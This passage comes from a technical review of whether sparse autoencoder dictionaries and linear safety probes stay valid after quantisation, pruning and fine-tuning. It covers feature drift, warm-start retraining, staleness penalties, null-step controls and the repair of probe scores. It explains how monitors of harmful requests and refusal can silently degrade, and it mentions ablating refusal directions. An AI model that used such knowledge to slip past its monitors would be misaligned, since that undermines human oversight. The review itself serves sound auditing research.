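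Choosing the 64 features by their activations in the base model worked much less well. Removing the resulting direction left about 70% of responses safe, and the two selections shared only 5 features. Part of this difference may come from the prompts, because the chat model received its usual template and the base model a plainer format. Still, the experiment shows that a base dictionary can contain directions that control refusal in the chat model, even if nobody would have picked them out by studying the base model. An auditor who keeps the base model's labels may therefore be unable to tell from them which features relate to harmful requests.

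### How a small shift changes the features

Features can also change a great deal when the activations hardly seem to move. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned every weight of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks. The study compared the activations before and after, first directly and then through the unchanged Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries. With 2,000 training examples and dictionaries of 262,144 features, the cosine similarities were:

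| Training data | Layer 7: activations | Layer 7: features | Layer 22: activations | Layer 22: features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Much of the change came early. After 400 examples of MultiNLI, the similarity of the features at layer 22 had already fallen to 0.740. For the fourth task, tool calling, just 50 examples brought the similarity to 0.873.

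Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 are still 16 degrees apart and differ by 28% of their length. In the toy dictionary, a difference of this size can change which direction is active. The dictionary described the activation (2, 4) using only the direction (0.6, 0.8), with a squared error of 0.64. Suppose an update moves the activation to (0.8, 4.4), which has the same length and a cosine of exactly 0.96 with the original. The encoder now computes 0.8, 4.4 and 4.0. Only 4.4 exceeds the threshold of 4.2, so only the direction (0, 1) is active. The reconstruction is (0, 4.4), and the squared error is again 0.64.

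In this example, the error, unexplained variance and L0 are unchanged, but a different feature is active, so the cosine between the two lists of features is zero. In a larger dictionary, some directions must lie closer together, so a smaller shift is enough to swap one for another.

It is therefore hard to say how much of Chopra's result reflects a change in what the model represents and how much reflects swapping between features with similar meanings. Chopra interprets it as a change in meaning, but doesn't report reconstruction error or check whether the old labels still fit, which would help settle the question. Swapping is still a problem for an auditor who watches particular features, because those features may stop activating.

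Chopra also concludes that safety training disrupts early layers more than late ones, because the analysis found 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. These counts are weak evidence because the method lists the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change, and it found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The cosine similarities in the table suggest the opposite conclusion.

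### Pruned models

Pruning studies show another way a good reconstruction score can mislead. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, deletes the smallest weights. Wanda instead multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and deletes the weights with the lowest products, so a small weight may survive if its input is typically large. Borobia and colleagues applied both methods to two Gemma models and tested Google DeepMind's existing dictionaries at layer 12. The table includes perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

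| Model | Pruning | Variance unexplained | L0 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| | Wanda, 30% | 0.016 | 10.4 | 822 |
| | Wanda, 50% | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| | Magnitude, 50% | 0.077 | 4.5 | over 1,000,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 89.4 | 410 |
| | Wanda, 30% | 0.283 | 93.1 | 489 |
| | Wanda, 50% | 0.373 | 111.9 | 904 |
| | Magnitude, 50% | 0.533 | 57.9 | 303,290 |

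Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing dictionaries remain usable on models pruned by up to 50% with Wanda. For Gemma 3, the reconstruction figures support this, since unexplained variance only rises from 0.011 to 0.024 and L0 hardly changes. But the pruned model had almost stopped working, as its perplexity, expressed as loss, rose from 4.2 to 10.4. Nobody would deploy this model, and reconstructing its activations well doesn't show that a dictionary describes a working one. A few very large coordinates may account for most of the variance in Gemma 3's activations, so a dictionary could score well by reconstructing only those.

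The most encouraging result is for Gemma 2 2B with 30% Wanda pruning, where reconstruction and perplexity both stayed fairly close to the original model's. Even there, the unpruned model's perplexity was oddly high, which the researchers suspect comes from testing on short passages.

These comparisons show whether the old dictionary does worse than it used to, but an auditor may also want to know how much better a new one would be. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, pruned Gemma 2 2B by 50% with Wanda and trained a new dictionary on the result. On the residual stream, the old dictionary explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model and the new one explained 88.3%. However, the old one raised the loss less when spliced into the model, by 0.11 compared with 0.17 for the new one.

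They also tested whether changing the features for one attribute, such as a city's country, left the other attributes unchanged. The new dictionary scored higher on all three attributes of cities, and the old one scored higher on all three attributes of Nobel laureates. At least for this model and layer, retraining would have helped very little.

In Duan's experiment with Gemma 2 2B quantised to 6 bits, only 5% of the features in the quarter with the weakest peak activations survived, compared with 92% in the quarter with the strongest. Statistics from the original model alone predicted survival with an AUC of 0.97. Of the features that broke under either quantisation or magnitude pruning, 79% broke under both. An auditor can use these results to decide which features to recheck first.

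Borobia and colleagues found no sign that the broken features were less important than the others. They trained dictionaries on the original and pruned models and picked out the features that matched best and worst between the two. Switching off a well-matched feature changed the model's output by about as much as switching off a badly matched one, with a difference of at most 1.2%.

### Checking what the features mean

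A new dictionary with excellent scores may still be less useful than the old one. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared dictionaries trained on base models with dictionaries trained on fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned models' dictionaries had much lower reconstruction error and L0 on average, but the base models' dictionaries were far better at detecting machine-generated text.

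Spliced loss can be even less informative. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested dictionaries whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. They matched fully trained dictionaries on spliced loss, even though they explained only 27–43% of the variance, compared with 81% for a fully trained one. An old dictionary could score well on spliced loss even if its directions mean very little in the new model.

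An auditor can check an old label directly by collecting the texts that now activate its feature most strongly and testing whether the label still predicts them. This is manageable if the auditor checks only the features that the audit relies on. For the most important features, the auditor can also switch them off or amplify them in the new model and see whether its behaviour changes as the label predicts.

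### Which updates and layers look safe

The case for reusing a dictionary is strongest after eight-bit quantisation, which 99.1% of Duan's Gemma features survived. It is weaker after quantisation to lower precision or magnitude pruning. When Duan removed the smallest 16% of weights in Gemma 2 2B, perplexity rose by 6%, but at most 39% of features survived. Wanda pruning at 30% sparsity looks better on reconstruction, but none of these studies used a fixed dictionary to track individual features through it.

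A dictionary trained on a base model usually reconstructs the chat version's activations well. This held for Mistral, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and two generations of Qwen, but not for Gemma v1. An auditor can reasonably start with the base dictionary but should check its labels, because of the drift Galichin and colleagues found. Results are less predictable after fine-tuning for a single task. The Mistral mathematics model and the Gemma Python model gave opposite results, and Chopra found large changes in features after a few hundred examples.

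An old dictionary generally looks safer to reuse on early layers than on late ones. In Chopra's experiments, features changed much less at layer 7 than at layer 22, and Gupte, Cai and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B over five rounds of training on model-generated text (*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, 2026). But Galichin and colleagues found about the same share of strongly changed tokens in early layers (13.0%) as in late ones (12.7%), and a larger share in the middle (17.1%). An early layer is therefore a safer choice after narrow fine-tuning than after full chat training, and it may not contain the features an auditor wants.

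All of these models have 9 billion parameters or fewer, so the results are weak evidence of how well dictionaries for the largest models will work after an update. If only reconstruction has worsened, a little further training may fix it. Even if an old dictionary scores well, the updated model may have new behaviour that none of the dictionary's features describe.

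## Updating an old dictionary by further training

An auditor can often repair a dictionary that no longer fits the model by training it a little longer on activations from the updated model. Training starts from the old dictionary's weights instead of random ones, which researchers call a warm start. The new dictionary has the same number of features as the old one, in the same order.

### The procedure and its savings

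A warm start takes four steps:

1. Load the old encoder, decoder, biases and thresholds, and keep an unchanged copy for comparison.
2. Collect a few million activations from the updated model at the same layer. Include the opening markers and chat-template tokens, which old dictionaries tend to reconstruct badly.
3. Continue training with the same sparsity penalty, raising the learning rate gradually at the start and lowering it to zero at the end.
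4. Save the features in their original order, and repeat the tests of reconstruction, L0 and spliced loss.

Further training adjusts each feature but never swaps two features, so feature 500 in the old dictionary becomes feature 500 in the new one. The auditor can then compare each old feature with the new feature of the same number. For 65,536 features, this takes 65,536 comparisons, whereas two separately trained dictionaries of that size have about 4.3 billion possible pairs.

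In 2024, researchers tried a warm start: they took the dictionary they had trained on 800 million tokens from the Mistral-7B base model and trained it on 5 million more from the chat model. The original dictionary had already mostly worked on the chat model unchanged. The updated one reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well as a dictionary trained on that model from scratch, and it used fewer features per token. It also handled the unusually large activations that the unchanged dictionary could not reconstruct. The further training took about a tenth as many steps as the original training. Steps fell less than tokens because the researchers also cut the batch size from 4,096 activations to 256. This was their first attempt, and they didn't check whether the features were still interpretable.

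At the speed Goodfire reached with Kimi K2, one machine would collect 5 million activations in six minutes and 800 million in 16 hours.

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used warm starts to follow Pythia-410M through its training. Their method, SAE-Track, trains a dictionary on the first saved version of the model and starts each later dictionary from the previous one. The first dictionary took 300 million tokens, and each later one took 5 or 15 million. Together, the nearly 60 dictionaries took about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with about 17 billion if each had used 300 million. On the final version of the model, the warm-started dictionary behaved much like one trained from scratch. But the saved versions were at most 5,000 training steps apart, out of 143,000, so many of the changes between them were probably smaller than those between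 two releases.

Warm starts can also work between layers, where the activations differ more. In *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues initialised dictionaries for Pythia-160M from those of neighbouring layers. After training on 100 million tokens, these dictionaries did about as well as ones trained from scratch on a billion. Some layers still needed training from scratch, so the total number of training steps fell by only 42–46%.

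These ratios partly reflect how little data a dictionary needs for good reconstruction, even when trained from scratch. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries from scratch on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens, with the same number of training steps for each. On Gemma 2 2B, even the dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens came close to those trained on 500 million on spliced loss. The Mistral researchers compared their result with a dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, but not with one trained on 5 million, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the reduction in training data came from reusing the old weights. A warm start may be more useful for keeping the old features than for reaching good reconstruction with less data.

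### The staleness penalty

In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte and colleagues calculate how much reconstruction error comes from keeping an old dictionary. They use a simplified dictionary, a linear autoencoder, which has no sparsity penalty and fewer directions than the residual stream has dimensions. Its $k$ directions are perpendicular and have length 1. If they form the columns of a matrix $W$, the reconstruction of an activation $x$ is $Px$, where $P = WW^\top$. For activations with an average of zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the expected squared error is

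$$\mathcal{L}(P) = \mathbb{E}\lVert x - Px\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) - \mathrm{tr}(P\Sigma).$$

The trace of $\Sigma$ is the total variance, and $\mathrm{tr}(P\Sigma)$ is the part the dictionary captures. The best dictionary uses the $k$ directions along which the activations vary most.

Let $P_{old}$ be the best projection for the old model and $P_{new}$ the best one for the updated model. Applying both to the updated model's activations and subtracting the errors cancels the total variance, which leaves the staleness penalty:

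$$S = \mathcal{L}(P_{old}) - \mathcal{L}(P_{new}) = \mathrm{tr}\big[(P_{new} - P_{old})\,\Sigma\big].$$

It can't be negative, because no projection of the same size does better than $P_{new}$ on the new activations.

In a two-dimensional example, the old model's activations vary most along the horizontal axis, and the dictionary has only that direction. After the update, the main axis has turned by 30 degrees. The variance is 4 along the new main axis and 1 at right angles to it, for a total of 5. Along a direction at an angle $\theta$ from the main axis, the variance is $4\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta$. The old direction therefore captures 3 + 0.25 = 3.25 and leaves an error of 1.75. A new dictionary would capture 4 and leave an error of 1, so the penalty is 0.75. For other angles, it is

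$$S = (4 - 1)\sin^2\theta.$$

A turn of 15 degrees would cost only 0.20, and a quarter turn would cost 3. With more dimensions and directions, the penalty still depends on the angles between the old and new sets of directions. Gupte and colleagues show that

$$(\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1})\,\lVert\sin\Theta\rVert^2 \;\le\; S \;\le\; (\lambda_1 - \lambda_d)\,\lVert\sin\Theta\rVert^2,$$

where the $\lambda$s are the variances along the new model's principal directions, from largest to smallest, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $\lVert\sin\Theta\rVert^2$ adds up the squared sines of the angles. In the example, both limits equal 0.75.

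A larger error doesn't always mean that a dictionary is stale. Suppose the main axis stays the same but the variances rise from 4 and 1 to 5 and 2. The old dictionary's error doubles from 1 to 2, but a new dictionary would have the same error, so the penalty is zero. Larger variances can also raise L0 in a dictionary with fixed thresholds. If a coordinate is normally distributed around zero and counts as active when its absolute value exceeds 3, raising its variance from 4 to 5 makes it active 18% of the time instead of 13%. An auditor can estimate the penalty by continuing to train the dictionary on a sample of new activations and measuring how far the error falls.

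### Five generations of updates

The same study tested warm starts on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B as each went through five generations of further training. In each generation, the model trained only on text written by its predecessor, about 5 million tokens. A control series started from the same model and used the same number of tokens and training steps, but trained on fresh text from the Pile, a public collection of mostly human writing. Gupte and colleagues define damage as how much worse the first series scores than the control at the same generation, which separates the effect of model-written text from that of further training in general.

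By the fifth generation, the models themselves had got worse, with perplexity on human text 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

For Pythia, the researchers tested dictionaries of three sizes and three designs at layer 8 of 12. For Gemma, they tested one dictionary at each of layers 5, 12 and 19. They applied each original dictionary unchanged to every generation, then trained it further on each generation separately, with three random seeds. Each run started from the original dictionary, so errors couldn't build up from one run to the next.

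Besides reconstruction and L0, they measured how much a few features can predict about a text. They used 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying someone's profession from a biography or the language of a passage. For each task, they trained one classifier on the one, two or five features whose average activation differed most between the two answers, and another on all the features. If only the classifier trained on a few features gets worse, the dictionary still captures the information but spreads it over more features.

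| Damage relative to the control | Pythia, old dictionary | Pythia, after further training | Gemma, old dictionary | Gemma, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Grows with each generation | Mostly gone | Small at layer 5, large at layer 19 | Nearly gone |
| L0 | Grows with each generation | Much smaller | Small at layer 5, large at layer 19 | Small gap left at layer 19 |
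| Classifiers with one to five features | Grows, most for one feature | Remains | Clearest at layer 12 | Much smaller at layer 12 |

In Pythia, classifiers with access to all the features did about as well as the control's, both before and after further training. The features together still contained the information, but individual features had become less reliable signs of it.

Two further tests gave mixed results. In the first, researchers train a classifier on biographies in which profession and gender always go together, switch off the features most related to gender, and check whether the classifier gets better at identifying professions. At the fifth generation, the Pythia dictionaries did worse than the control at most settings of this test, and further training didn't consistently help. In Gemma, further training reduced the damage but didn't always remove it. In the second test,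 researchers check whether switching off the features for one category leaves classifiers for the other categories unharmed. They found no consistent damage in either model.

The linear autoencoder suggests why a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful features. If someone rotates its directions within the space they cover, the reconstruction doesn't change. Suppose one feature is 2 for medical text and 0 for other text, and another is 2 for formal text and 0 for informal text. A rotation by 45 degrees changes the values as follows:

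| Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, informal | (2, 0) | (1.4, −1.4) |
| Medical, formal | (2, 2) | (2.8, 0) |
| Other, informal | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Other, formal | (0, 2) | (1.4, 1.4) |

Before the rotation, a threshold on the first feature separates medical text from the rest. Afterwards, a threshold on either feature gets at most three of the four kinds of text right. A classifier that uses both features can still separate medical text by subtracting the second feature from the first, which gives 2.8 for medical text and 0 for the rest. A real dictionary can't rotate this freely, because its activations can't be negative and the sparsity penalty favours some directions. The argument therefore shows only that features can degrade while reconstruction recovers.

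The experiment doesn't show whether a new dictionary would have done better. The researchers trained none from scratch on the later generations, so the damage in Pythia could be in the warm-started dictionaries or in the model itself. Because the researchers subtracted the control's scores, the results also don't show how much harm ordinary further training does on its own, which matters more for most releases. They trained each series of models only once. Gemma's low-precision weights may also have rounded away small updates, which could explain part of the difference between the two models.

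### Keeping the old labels

A feature keeps its number after a warm start, which makes its old label easy to find but doesn't show whether the label still fits. The label can be wrong because further training moved the feature's direction, or because the updated model activates the same direction on different text, as Galichin and colleagues found when they used unchanged dictionaries on chat models.

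Ghilardi and colleagues found some support for keeping labels. When they moved dictionaries between layers, many features kept the tokens that activated them most strongly, especially those that were easiest to interpret. However, they compared layers within one model, and shared top tokens are little evidence of how features behave at weaker activations.

Xu and colleagues found more change. They followed 256 randomly chosen features by number through Pythia-410M's training. Some kept their meaning, some took on a new one, and others that started as noise gradually became meaningful. One feature first activated on "firm" in both "firm mattress" and "law firm", but by the end its strongest activations were all on the business sense. A label written early in training would still have looked nearly right, but it would have included a sense the feature no longer picked out. The model started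 from random weights, so its features probably changed more than they would between two releases. Even so, the researchers present SAE-Track as a tool for studying training and say that strict tracking of features is impractical.

They also found that a feature's direction often kept moving after its meaning had settled. A changed direction is therefore a reason to check the feature's label, but not proof that the label is wrong. Large changes are more worrying. Ghosh and colleagues matched features between dictionaries trained on 5 million and 500 million tokens and gave one example at each level of similarity. In a pair with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair above 0.8, both responded to comparative words, such as those followed by "than". One example per level is not enough to determine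 a cutoff.

Auditors can reasonably keep the old labels provisionally and screen them with the same feature-by-feature correlations used for an unchanged dictionary, except that the new model now runs with the new dictionary. Features with a low correlation or a large change in direction need new labels. Any feature the audit relies on needs its label tested, even if it passes the screen.

For the full Qwen3.5-27B suite, a screen that cleared nine in ten features would cut the cost of describing and testing labels from about $485,000 to about $48,500. The share it would clear between two real releases is unknown.

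### The null-step control

Further training moves a dictionary's features even if the model doesn't change, because the training text may be different, the batches arrive in a new order, and the old dictionary may not have been fully trained. An auditor therefore can't tell from a feature's movement alone whether the model update caused it.

*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the documentation for an anonymous paper titled *Retraining Is the Confound*, describes a way to separate feature drift caused by retraining the dictionary from drift caused by changes in the model. The researchers continue training the original dictionary on activations from the original model, using the same recipe as for the updated model. Because the model is the same, retraining must have caused all of the drift. They can then compare the drift after a real update with this baseline.

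For example, suppose the average cosine between a feature's old and new directions is 0.900 after an update. The average movement, measured as one minus the cosine, is 0.100. If the control gives a cosine of 0.905, its movement is 0.095, which is 95% as large, so nearly all of the apparent change would have happened without the update.

The researchers applied the control to a small model fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, using both example answers and reinforcement learning. For one type of dictionary at layer 18, the documentation gives a "raw share" of 95.1%, or 91.3% after a correction for features that training left frozen. It doesn't define the share, which is most likely the control's movement as a fraction of the movement after real fine-tuning, as in the example above. If so, most of the movement came from retraining the dictionary. The percentage doesn't measure how many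 features kept their meaning, so an auditor can't use it to work out how many labels are still correct.

The researchers repeated the control with 12 random seeds at each layer but fine-tuned the model only once. Their figures therefore capture the randomness of dictionary training much better than the variation between fine-tuning runs.

The result also casts doubt on some of the movement that Xu and colleagues observed, since they retrained the dictionary for every saved version. They found a similar pattern when they repeated the process from the last version to the first. But they retrained the dictionary at every step of that series too, so it doesn't separate changes in the model from the effects of retraining. The same problem arises whenever further training is used to detect changes in a model, as researchers did with deliberately backdoored models in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits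 Thread.

The control roughly doubles the compute needed for a warm start, but the total is still small compared with training from scratch. It should use the same number of tokens and the same settings as the real run. Repeating the control several times gives a range of movement for each feature, and the auditor can then prioritize features that moved beyond their range after the update. Features that moved less still need the correlation screen.

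### Rebuilding from scratch

A newly trained dictionary isn't tied to the old one's features, but it makes releases much harder to compare. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights.

One study compared two dictionaries by pairing each feature in one with a feature in the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. It did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of features were shared between dictionaries with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, and 30% between dictionaries with about 131,000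 features on Llama 3 8B.

If an auditor rebuilt such a Llama dictionary with a new seed, about 92,000 features would have no close counterpart even if the model hadn't changed. A feature's disappearance would therefore be very weak evidence of what the update changed. Most of the old labels would also have no obvious matching feature in the new dictionary.

Some of the features found by only one dictionary were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activations well. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. These differences are a reason to rebuild the dictionary occasionally, because a warm start also carries over the old dictionary's gaps. An auditor could train one new dictionary to look for missing features and keep the warm-started one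 for comparisons over time.

The rotation problem may also explain part of the disagreement between seeds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tested this on artificial data with 100 known features, of which 80 had distinct directions and the other 20 lay in the same two-dimensional plane. Dictionaries with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane reappeared in another dictionary only about a quarter of the time. The dictionaries found the same plane but split it into different features. In such cases, an auditor may be able to track a group of related features across releases even if the individual features don't match.

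More training data makes features more reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues used the same definition of a shared feature to compare their smaller training runs on Gemma 2 2B with the 500-million-token run:

| Training tokens | ReLU dictionary, shared features | BatchTopK dictionary, shared features |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

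ReLU dictionaries keep every positive activation, while BatchTopK dictionaries keep only the largest ones in each batch. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU dictionaries were more similar across training seeds than dictionaries using TopK, a design closely related to BatchTopK, even at the same level of sparsity.

Reconstruction stops improving long before the features stabilize. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained dictionaries on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction leveled off by the 20th pass through the data, but agreement between the features from different random seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* similarly reports dictionaries that seemed fully trained when judged by reconstruction, although their directions were hardly more alike than random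 ones. Stopping an update when reconstruction levels off may therefore produce features that a second run wouldn't find.

Using the same seed for every release may help a little. Google DeepMind used one seed for all the Gemma Scope dictionaries, and Paulo and Belrose suspect this is why other researchers could match features between neighbouring layers. None of these studies tested whether a shared seed also makes dictionaries for two releases easier to compare.

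Another option is to train one dictionary on several versions of a model at once. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and later checkpoints from its reinforcement learning. They trained one dictionary per layer on the mixture, then froze it and applied it to every checkpoint. Each feature number therefore refers to the same direction in every checkpoint, and the dictionary can include features that appear only in later versions. The researchers argue that a chain of warm starts is poorly suited to finding such features, because each dictionary starts from the previous one's features.

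A shared dictionary needs activations from every version before training starts. When another release arrives, the auditor must either apply the frozen dictionary to a model it was not trained on or retrain on a larger mixture that includes the new activations. If retraining starts from random weights, the features will not keep their old numbers.

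## Checking and repairing probes after an update

Probes take little work to rebuild, but an outdated one is easy to overlook because it still returns a score for every prompt. An auditor can run the probe on the updated model and check its AUC and its error rates at the old threshold. A probe can pass the AUC check and still badly fail the threshold check, and the two kinds of failure need different repairs.

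### How often updates damage the ranking

Duan tested four types of probe on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B. One type detected harmful requests, another high-stakes situations, and a third personal information. The fourth, which Duan calls refusal-compliance, detected the unsafe requests in XSTest, a set of 450 prompts. Many of the safe prompts in XSTest also contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan trained five versions of each type per layer on different subsets of the training prompts.

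Duan then updated the models in twelve ways. Five were kinds of quantisation. Three were LoRA adapters, trained on general instructions, on refusals and on removing personal information, and three more were the same adapters merged into the weights. The last was a QLoRA adapter trained on refusals. Duan planned 2,880 cells, each a combination of model, probe type, update, layer and training subset, but three of the quantised versions existed only for Qwen, which left 2,520.

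| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (five kinds) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Merging an adapter into the weights made almost no difference, and nearly the same cells failed either way. The type of probe mattered much more. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal-compliance. The personal information probes may have failed more often partly because two of the seven kinds of fine-tuned model had been trained specifically to rewrite text containing personal information.

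These percentages are less precise than they would be with 2,520 independent cells, because all the fine-tuned cells come from eight trained adapters, four per model, and the five versions of each probe share most of their training data. When Duan retrained an adapter with three random seeds, the median change in AUC varied by at most 0.024, so a single unusual training run is unlikely to explain the results.

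*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) repeated part of the test with XSTest probes on Qwen2.5-3B and 7B. After LoRA or QLoRA training on 256 or 512 refusal examples, the average AUC of ordinary probes fell by 0.05 to 0.10. Quantisation lowered it by less than 0.005 on the 7B model and by 0.02 to 0.04 on the 3B model. These results support the distinction between quantisation and fine-tuning. But XSTest probes held up best in Duan's experiment, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a type of probe that held up after one fine-tune will hold up after another.

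Some much heavier updates did less damage. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained XSTest probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos then ran each probe unchanged on the developer's own chat model and on a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation, fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model. AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a second set of prompts that the probes had never seen.

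The AUC held up even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts are both normally distributed with the same spread, and their means are $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to $d$ = 1.81. In the simplest case, a turn of 30 degrees leaves cos 30° = 87% of that separation, or 1.57, and the AUC is still 0.87. The distilled models lost even less than this calculation predicts. One likely reason is that a probe reads only the part of an activation that lies along its weight vector, so any movement at right angles to that vector leaves the score unchanged.

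The angle between old and new directions is therefore a poor substitute for running the probe. Varshney (2026) also points out in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* that the cosine between two estimated directions depends partly on sampling noise. Even a value of 0.996 is hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts went into the estimates.

The choice of layer may explain some of the disagreement between Duan and Tsatsos. Duan pooled results from six fixed layers, while Tsatsos used the layers where a simple classifier worked best on the base model. Shire and Kim also selected the best layer on the old model. The AUC of their probes changed by at most 0.006 at that layer, but fell by as much as 0.106 at others. Duan's probes read a single token, while the others averaged over several. The studies also differ in their models, prompts and fine-tuning data, so nobody has isolated the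 cause.

### Predicting which probes will fail

An auditor with hundreds of probes might want to know which to check first. Duan trained standard machine-learning models to predict the change in a probe's AUC from information available before anyone runs the updated model. The inputs included the kind of update, the layer, the probe's original AUC, and the distance between the average activations of the two classes.

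A simpler approach is to look up the average drop in similar cells, for example all LoRA updates at layer 12. Duan compared the best prediction model with the best of eight such averages, leaving a whole group of cells out of the training data each time. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

| Left out of training | Best simple average | Best prediction model |
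|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One type of probe | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One of the two language models | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

When 30% of the cells could be rechecked, the predictions identified up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did. The gain was smallest for an unseen language model, where it fell short of the 0.05 margin Duan had set for success. Two models are too few to learn how models differ.

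Prediction also saves little work when stored prompts can be reused, because rerunning them takes minutes and one pass can collect the activations for every probe and layer. It is more useful for probes that need newly labelled answers from each model.

### Repairing the ranking with a realignment map

New probes typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC, so Duan tried to repair the old ones with a realignment map. The map requires paired activations from the two models but no labels, and one map per layer works for every probe at that layer.

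Duan tested the map on 216 cells, of which 105 had not lost enough AUC to need a repair. For each of the other 111, Duan looked for the repair that took the least work, starting with the map, then recalibrating the scores, training on a few labelled examples, and full retraining. The map was enough in all 111. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse, so the success depended on matching each prompt's old and new activations.

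But the criterion for success was lenient. A repair passed if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. A probe whose AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.60 would therefore pass at 0.71, having recovered less than a third of the loss.

The average results were much better than the criterion required. Privacy probes started with an AUC of 0.855, lost 0.13 to 0.15, and recovered to between 0.853 and 0.861 after repair. Probes for harmful requests recovered to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 originally. The repaired figures are for the best label-free repair in each case, so they may slightly overstate how well repair works. Duan doesn't specify how to fit the map, which makes the result harder to reproduce.

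The finding that no probe needed its scores recalibrated is less informative. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which recalibration normally preserves, so a test based on AUC can't show whether a repaired probe needs recalibration.

Bakker and Louizos tried to make probes less dependent on the model's exact coordinates. They described each prompt by the angles between its activations and those of a fixed set of "anchor" prompts, and trained the probe on those angles. When they joined the activations from six layers into one vector, fine-tuning lowered these probes' AUC by at most 0.012 on the 7B model and 0.042 on the 3B model, compared with up to 0.081 and 0.098 for the ordinary probes.

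Much of this gain may come from using six layers, because anchored probes that read only one layer did worse than ordinary probes on the 7B model after most updates. The anchors' activations came from the original model. Recomputing them on the updated model gave mixed results, so an auditor who uses this method should save the original activations. The method does not help with existing ordinary probes, which would still need a map or retraining.

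### False alarms after public releases

Duan recorded one sign that AUC might understate the damage. For harmful requests, the median AUC fell by 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 0.10. The latter figure is noisy because 1% of about 150 benign test prompts is one or two prompts. It also applies only if the auditor sets a new threshold for the updated model. If the old threshold stays in place, the false-positive rate can change too.

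Shire and Kim measured this on public models with up to 9 billion parameters. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts on the old model, then counted how many it flagged on the new one. To reduce the influence of any one sample, they repeated this with 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts, using one part to set the threshold and the other to test it. They considered a threshold damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubled or fell to half or less.

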